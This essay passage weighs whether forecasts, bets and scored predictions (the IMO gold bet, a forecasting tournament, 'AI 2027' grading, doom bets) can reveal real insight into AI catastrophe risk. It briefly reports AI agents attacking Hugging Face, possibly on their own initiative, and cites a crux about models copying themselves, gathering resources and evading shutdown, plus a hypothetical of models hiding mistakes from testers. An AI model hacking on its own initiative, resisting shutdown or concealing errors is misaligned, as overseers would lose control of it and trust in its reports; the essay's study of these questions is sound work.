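The sceptics of 2023 said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would move them, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. One of the cruxes came close to describing this. It was whether, by 2030, developers would try to disable or destroy a system that had cost at least $10 million because it had sought power, for example by hacking on its own initiative. Whether the attack and OpenAI's response qualify depends partly on whether the agents acted on their own initiative, which LeCun disputes. The median sceptic thought the crux had only a 5% chance of resolving yes, but expected a yes to raise the probability of catastrophe to just 0.2%.

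A yes on the METR question would have a larger effect, but the attack alone is not enough for a yes, which requires a finding that models can copy themselves, gather resources and evade shutdown. The median sceptic would then go to 1%, a much larger move than eight weeks of conversation produced, while the median concerned participant would stay at 25%. The gap in percentage points would be about the same as at the start, but the ratio of the concerned group's odds to the sceptics' odds would fall from about 330 to about 33.

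People's predictions about their own reactions are not very reliable, however. The concerned participants often said that new policies would change their estimates little, but several lowered their estimates within weeks when policymakers began to pay attention. The concerned participants also estimated the chance of catastrophe if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. Their median estimate was 37% after about ten minutes' thought, but 17% when they later spent about an hour on the question. The sceptics could likewise have reacted to the attack much more than they predicted, or less.

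Each group could also count some of the events of 2026 as confirmation of its view. The concerned participants had warned that AI systems might do harm in pursuit of their goals, and the sceptics had said that people would notice dangerous behaviour and act. If the dialogue were repeated, the sceptics would probably give higher estimates than in 2023, and talking to the other group would probably still change them little.

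The organisers could learn more from a repeat by changing what some participants do. They might randomly assign half the sceptics to spend the eight weeks testing AI models for dangerous behaviour, while the rest read and talked as before. Half the concerned participants could spend the time forecasting ordinary events and checking how often their long arguments failed. If the people who gained the other side's experience changed their views much more than those who only heard about it, unshareable evidence would look like a better explanation of the 2023 failure than it does now.

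## Near-term predictions and bets as a test of unshareable insight

People who cannot explain what they know may still be able to predict what will happen next, and a listener can check a forecast without understanding where it came from. Ben didn't need to see the captain's barometer, because he had counted how often Ana's announcements came before rain. If a person's feel for AI is a real skill, their forecasts about AI should be better than those of people who lack it.

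This test works only if the forecast follows from the insight and the other side thinks it less likely. Suppose a researcher senses that training teaches models to hide their mistakes. She gives a 60% chance that testers will catch the next big model doing so in at least one trial in twenty, and a sceptic gives 20%. If it happens, the result was three times as probable on her view as on his, so a listener who had trusted them equally should now favour her view by 3 to 1. If she predicts only that models will get better at mathematics, the sceptic will probably agree, and the listener will learn nothing from her success about which of them to trust. If she correctly predicts that a company will miss a release date, the listener has some reason to trust her judgement of companies, but no more reason to trust her sense of what training does to models.

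### The olympiad forecasts

In 2021, the one question Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky could find to disagree on was whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano recorded his forecast as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16%. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that its model had reached gold-medal standard. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the model worked under the rules for human contestants, in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet. Christiano accepted that he had lost the bet.

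The result was twice as probable on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's. Had no AI won gold, that outcome would have been only about 1.1 times as probable on Christiano's forecast as on Yudkowsky's (92% against 84%). Forecasts this close together cannot change a listener's opinion much.

Christiano had written down in advance how a gold medal would change his other opinions. His probability that transformative AI would arrive by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff, in which AI improves very abruptly, from 30% to about 50%, implying likelihood ratios of 2 and about 2.3. But he wrote that the question mainly tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and revealed little about "deep facts about intelligence". He and Yudkowsky had looked for a question that bore on those facts, but found none they disagreed about.

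Suppose a listener trusts the two men equally and takes their views to imply a 22% and a 95% chance of catastrophe, roughly the figures on record for them. Her own estimate is then the average, 58.5%. If the gold medal favours Yudkowsky's whole view of AI by 2 to 1, her estimate should rise to about 71%. But each man had spent at most a few hours on the forecast. If she thinks there is only a one in five chance that the forecasts came from their wider views, and that otherwise they were guesses that could as easily have been reversed, the ratio falls to about 1.14 to 1 and her estimate rises only to about 61%.

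Yudkowsky's forecast was not unusual either. One reader of the post guessed that most people working in deep learning would put the chance above 16%, and another put the chance at 30%. An engineer who said 30% and had no theory of catastrophe would have beaten Yudkowsky by almost as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano.

### The tournament of 2022

We can't learn much about anyone's judgement from a single question, so it helps to look at a longer record. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Karger and colleagues reported that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI over the long run, and four months of argument failed to bring the sides together. By mid-2025, events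 had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

Four of the 38 questions concerned the olympiad and three standard tests of language models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that AI did better than either group expected. On average, the specialists had given the actual results a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For the olympiad gold, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. On each of the four questions, the specialists gave the result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The combined ratio would be about 65 if the questions were independent, but they are far from independent, because one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, could explain all four results.

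The specialists' success on AI looks less like insight when compared with their forecasts about climate technology. They expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32. The true figure was 0.01. Specialists also predicted a lower cost for hydrogen made with renewable electricity than superforecasters did, and it cost more than either group predicted. The specialists predicted more change on both subjects, which made them more accurate than superforecasters on AI and less accurate on climate. We would see the same pattern if people generally expect too much of their own fields and AI happened to exceed expectations.

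Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. People's accuracy also did not clearly correlate with their views about long-term risks, including the risk from AI.

One way to read this is that neither camp's view of catastrophe comes from better judgement about the world. If either the concerned participants or the sceptics understood something important that the other side missed, we might expect some of it to show in their other forecasts. On this reading, sceptics can't defend superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk by saying that superforecasters have better judgement, and worried specialists can't defend their own estimates that way either.

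Alternatively, the tournament may have been too weak a test to reveal a real difference. Many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly, so two simple rules (assume no change, or extend the current trend) did at least as well as individual forecasters. Most questions also concerned topics unrelated to what divides the camps, such as the price of hydrogen.

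Luck matters a lot in contests of this size. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) analyses a mathematical model of such contests and finds that even 100 questions are too few to reveal differences in long-run accuracy. Suppose every event has a 50% chance of happening. One forecaster's estimates are always off by 10 percentage points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and another's are always off by 20. If we score them by squared error, the worse forecaster will beat the better one about 9% of the time over 100 questions, 20% over 38 and 40% over four.

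The sample of 169 participants helps, but is perhaps still too small. If luck accounted for 70% of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and concern about AI would appear as about 0.16, and a study of this size would fail to detect it more than 40% of the time.

The tournament seems to me a weak test of insight into AI specifically, but it could detect a large gap in general forecasting skill. Educated members of the public scored so badly on the same questions that they would have ranked at about the third percentile of the participants. There was no large gap in skill between the camps.

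### Forecasting AI alone

An AI Digest survey asked 421 people to forecast AI progress during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them as mostly junior and worried. Three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that machines able to do every job would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Their median forecasts were very close on one test of machine learning research and one of hard mathematics, but they expected the leading companies' annualised revenue to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

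People who expected machines to match humans at every job by 2030 were about as accurate in their near-term predictions as those who expected it later. Epoch AI offers a good explanation in the disagreement between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario "AI 2027", and Ege Erdil, who expects the same developments to take decades. They differ less about how fast test scores will rise than about what high scores mean, so more predictions of test scores would not reveal which of them is right.

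The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey of experts, superforecasters and the public, has the same difficulty. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, so the jump may exaggerate the improvement.

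In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long a skilled person needs for them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR estimated this length at 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos.

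Both groups made these errors about speed, so the errors give us no reason to prefer either group. The individual answers are more promising. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on the programming problems by 2030, nearly double the median expert's figure. The institute plans to find out who was most accurate on such questions and what those people believe about other questions. If the most accurate forecasters of AI turned out to be much more or much less worried than the rest, that would be better evidence than the tournament's 38 questions provide.

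### Grading "AI 2027"

The AI Futures Project's scenario "AI 2027" made predictions detailed enough for the project to grade. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the descriptions had held up. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. The scenario had scores on a well-known programming test rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%.

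The 65% depends on some debatable choices. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the forecasters averaged by category. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%. The length of software task that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the expected pace compared with a central run of their forecasting model, but at 0.66 times compared with the graph they originally published, which contained an error. In a comment on the website Second Thoughts, one of the forecasters explained that AI's help with research scored low mainly because they had changed their minds about how much AI was helping at the start.

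The authors deserve credit for giving details that readers can dispute, since most people who write about AI do not. But grading those details assesses a story rather than a set of probabilities. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the authors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail, and that being specific is valuable even if the particular story is unlikely. If they never thought a given detail probable, its failure hardly counts against them, and nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio from it without knowing how probable they and their critics would have said it was.

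The grading also provides almost no evidence about danger. A LessWrong reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that nobody can grade a claim that a model was aligned until something goes badly wrong. People who expect AI to arrive quickly and do no harm could take the same 65% as support for their view.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that "What 2026 Looks Like", a 2021 essay by the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, got nearly everything right. Among the exceptions, he expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, though both happened in 2022, and he expected a wave of AI propaganda that didn't come. This record is impressive, and it is the kind that a real but hard-to-explain understanding of AI should produce. But the praise comes from Scott Alexander, who helped write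 "AI 2027", and we hear about Kokotajlo's essay partly because it succeeded. *2025 in AI predictions* lists bold forecasts that failed, including Elon Musk's that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year, and one that gave a 60% chance of an OpenAI model solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. We can't judge how much Kokotajlo's success should impress us without knowing how many people made comparable forecasts in 2021.

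### Betting on the end of the world

Critics often tell people who predict catastrophe to bet on it. A pessimist who wins cannot collect, so the optimist has to pay first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100. If AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan (2017) published the terms, under which he wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface.

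Taking the bet does not show that Yudkowsky thought the chance of doom by 2030 was at least 50%, because he could earn interest on the money. Let p be that chance. In 2017 money, Yudkowsky receives $100 at once and expects to repay 200(1 − p) dollars thirteen years later. If money earned no interest, he would come out ahead only if p were above 50%. But if money earns 5% a year after inflation, the $100 grows to 100 × 1.05¹³, or about $189, by 2030. He then comes out ahead if 200(1 − p) is less than 189, which is true when p is above about 6%.

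The same bet could therefore reflect a belief in probable doom or a fairly modest worry, depending on what else Yudkowsky could do with $100. Caplan regarded it mainly as a bet that interest rates after inflation would stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which money doubles in thirteen years. The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment how it differed from any other loan. Yudkowsky said the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning his, and he wanted to use Caplan's luck to keep the world going.

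A shorter term makes such a bet more informative. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, $250 in exchange for $500 on the same date in 2030. With less than four years to run, the break-even chance of doom at 5% interest is about 40%. Colbourn had already made a larger bet with Vasco Grilo, described in Grilo's *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI in 2024, and Colbourn will owe him €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or any heir is alive at the end of 2027. The break-even chance is again about 40%. Colbourn put the chance of extinction by then at a little under half.

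Even these bets are poor evidence of what Colbourn believes. Readers told him that he could do better by taking out an ordinary loan and giving the money to PauseAI. He replied that banks wouldn't lend to him without a steady income, and that he mainly wanted to show he was serious. A bet made for publicity is evidence that the bettor wants others to worry, which was already clear in Colbourn's case. Payment is also hard to guarantee. Grilo calculated that the bet was worthwhile for him if he could expect to receive at least 60% of what Colbourn would owe. But if Colbourn set aside the full sum as security, he would lose most of the benefit of having the money early.

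Caplan remarks that he has never met a pessimist who was borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years. This is a fair challenge to anyone nearly certain of doom within a few years, although lenders may refuse them, and many worried people would rather spend borrowed money on prevention than on holidays. The challenge has little force against someone who gives catastrophe a 10% chance over several decades, because she will very probably have to repay the loan.

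The outcome of a doom bet will not settle much either. If Colbourn is right, nobody will be alive to revise their views. Everyone being alive at the start of 2028 is about twice as probable on Grilo's view as on Colbourn's, the same ratio as in the olympiad case, and it would barely count against somebody who expects the catastrophe in 2045.

Bets on large changes that people could survive avoid some of these problems. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet that Karnofsky wins if AI transforms the world economy by the end of 2044, whether for good or ill. Both men could plausibly live to collect. But the bet tests only whether AI will have dramatic effects, and a person who expects dramatic effects may still be wrong about the danger.

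### A theory that is silent about the path

Yudkowsky answers people who find his near-term record thin by saying that the end may be easier to foresee than the path to it. This can be true. A gambler who plays roulette long enough will go broke, although nobody can predict a single spin, and it would be silly to demand that a mathematician predict the next number before believing her about the gambler.

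We believe the mathematician because she can show us the zero on the wheel, which gives the house its edge, and because many gamblers have gone broke before. There are no earlier AI catastrophes, so someone who predicts one without predicting the steps towards it needs premises that others can inspect, like the wheel. If she has them, the defence is fair, and she should be arguing for those premises. If she relies instead on an insight she can't put into words, the defence removes the only remaining way for anyone to find out whether she has it.

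If a theory gives near-term events the same probabilities as its rivals do, the likelihood ratio is 1, and its proponents cannot count those events as evidence for it over its rivals. Someone who tells critics that the path to catastrophe is too unpredictable to forecast cannot then count the attack on Hugging Face as confirmation. The claim becomes untestable if its proponents treat every alarming event as support and every quiet year as expected. Sceptics who say that AI will turn out fine in the long run, whatever accidents happen on the way, have likewise ruled out learning from those accidents.

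A theory that predicts AI catastrophe should at least say what would show that the prediction had failed. In a small prediction market, *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, traders bet on whether Yudkowsky would admit he was wrong if AI systems came to earn a larger share of world output than human workers and people survived the following two years. They gave a 46% chance that he would. It would be more useful for Yudkowsky to write down his own answer now.

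### What a good test would need

Michael Vassar took the other side of the bet described in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* and asked its author how to turn winning such bets into "people actually updating". Christiano had already done most of what this requires by writing down, three years in advance, how much a gold medal would change his view. Without such a statement, the loser can always decide afterwards that the question was unimportant.

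In a good test, both sides would first agree on a list of questions, their exact wording and who decides unclear cases, and would register the list before anyone knew the answers. The sceptical *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) deserves credit for publicly predicting that "nothing particularly scary happens" by the end of 2027, but Amodei and LeCun would already disagree about whether that prediction has failed. Even professionals get wording wrong. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct how it presented a question that asked panellists to predict the panel's own later verdict.

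Each side would then give its probability for every question. Suppose the concerned researcher and the sceptic agree on 20 questions about how new models will behave, and she gives each a 60% chance of a yes while he gives 30%. A yes favours her by 2 to 1, and a no favours him by 7 to 4. If her figures are right, we should expect about 12 yeses and 8 noes, which together favour her by about 47 to 1. If his are right, we should expect about 6 yeses and 14 noes, which favour him by about 40 to 1. Twenty questions would therefore be enough to tell whose figures are better, as long as the questions were independent. Questions about the same model would not be independent, so the list should cover several companies and several years.

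That result would show whose picture of AI systems is better, but both sides still have to say what it would imply about catastrophe. The sceptic, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, might say that losing badly would raise his estimate to 5%, which is a likelihood ratio of about 5. The researcher, who puts it at 30%, might say that losing would lower hers to 10%. Such promises can be checked, because the possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the present one. If she thinks she has a 90% chance of winning, a win should raise her estimate only to about 32%. Someone who promises to become much more worried after a win and no less worried after a loss has made a mistake or is not treating the bets as a real test.

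Some forecasters already do part of this. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard on the Effective Altruism Forum for the 2024 essay of that name, grades three of the essay's major predictions as on track and one as clearly wrong, with four still open or too early to judge. It also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. It does not include a sceptic's probabilities to compare with the essay's. People whose forecasts would be hazardous to publish could seal them, provided they later opened every one.

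Any set of short-term questions still leaves an inference from skill at predicting AI models to skill at predicting catastrophe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on events six to 24 months away, with a record of how machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets each perform. It also says that nobody yet knows how to apply such records to distant questions. Including forecasts over several time spans would partly address this. If the people who do best over one year also do best over five, it becomes more reasonable to trust them over twenty.

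Several questions on which people have already gone on record come due by 2030.

| Question | Due | Forecasts on record |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI do software tasks that take a person about three working weeks, 80% of the time? | End of 2026 | Yes, at the pace of "AI 2027" |
| Is the leading AI company worth $2.5 trillion, with $55 billion in annual revenue? | End of 2026 | Yes, in "AI 2027" |
| Is AI still not meaningfully improving itself? | End of 2027 | Yes, according to the sceptic who expects nothing scary |
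| Can AI do eight-hour software tasks, 80% of the time? | 2030 | Even chance by 2030 for the median expert, by 2028 for the median superforecaster |
| Has the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirmed that AGI exists? | 2030 | 9% from specialists, 1% from superforecasters |
| Has METR or a similar group found that models can copy themselves, gather resources and avoid shutdown? | 2030 | 25% from the concerned, 1% from sceptics |
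| Are there still people on the Earth's surface? | 1 January 2030 | Caplan has two bets that there will be |

Most of these questions are about speed. A yes from Bostrom would favour the specialists by 9 to 1, but it would bear mainly on when transformative AI arrives, the first of Growiec and Prettner's four probabilities. The METR question, which the Forecasting Research Institute found by asking opponents for the best near-term cruxes, is the only one on the list that comes close to addressing whether AI systems are becoming hard to control. Anyone who says they can sense the danger, or its absence, could help by proposing more questions like it and finding an opponent who expects a different answer.
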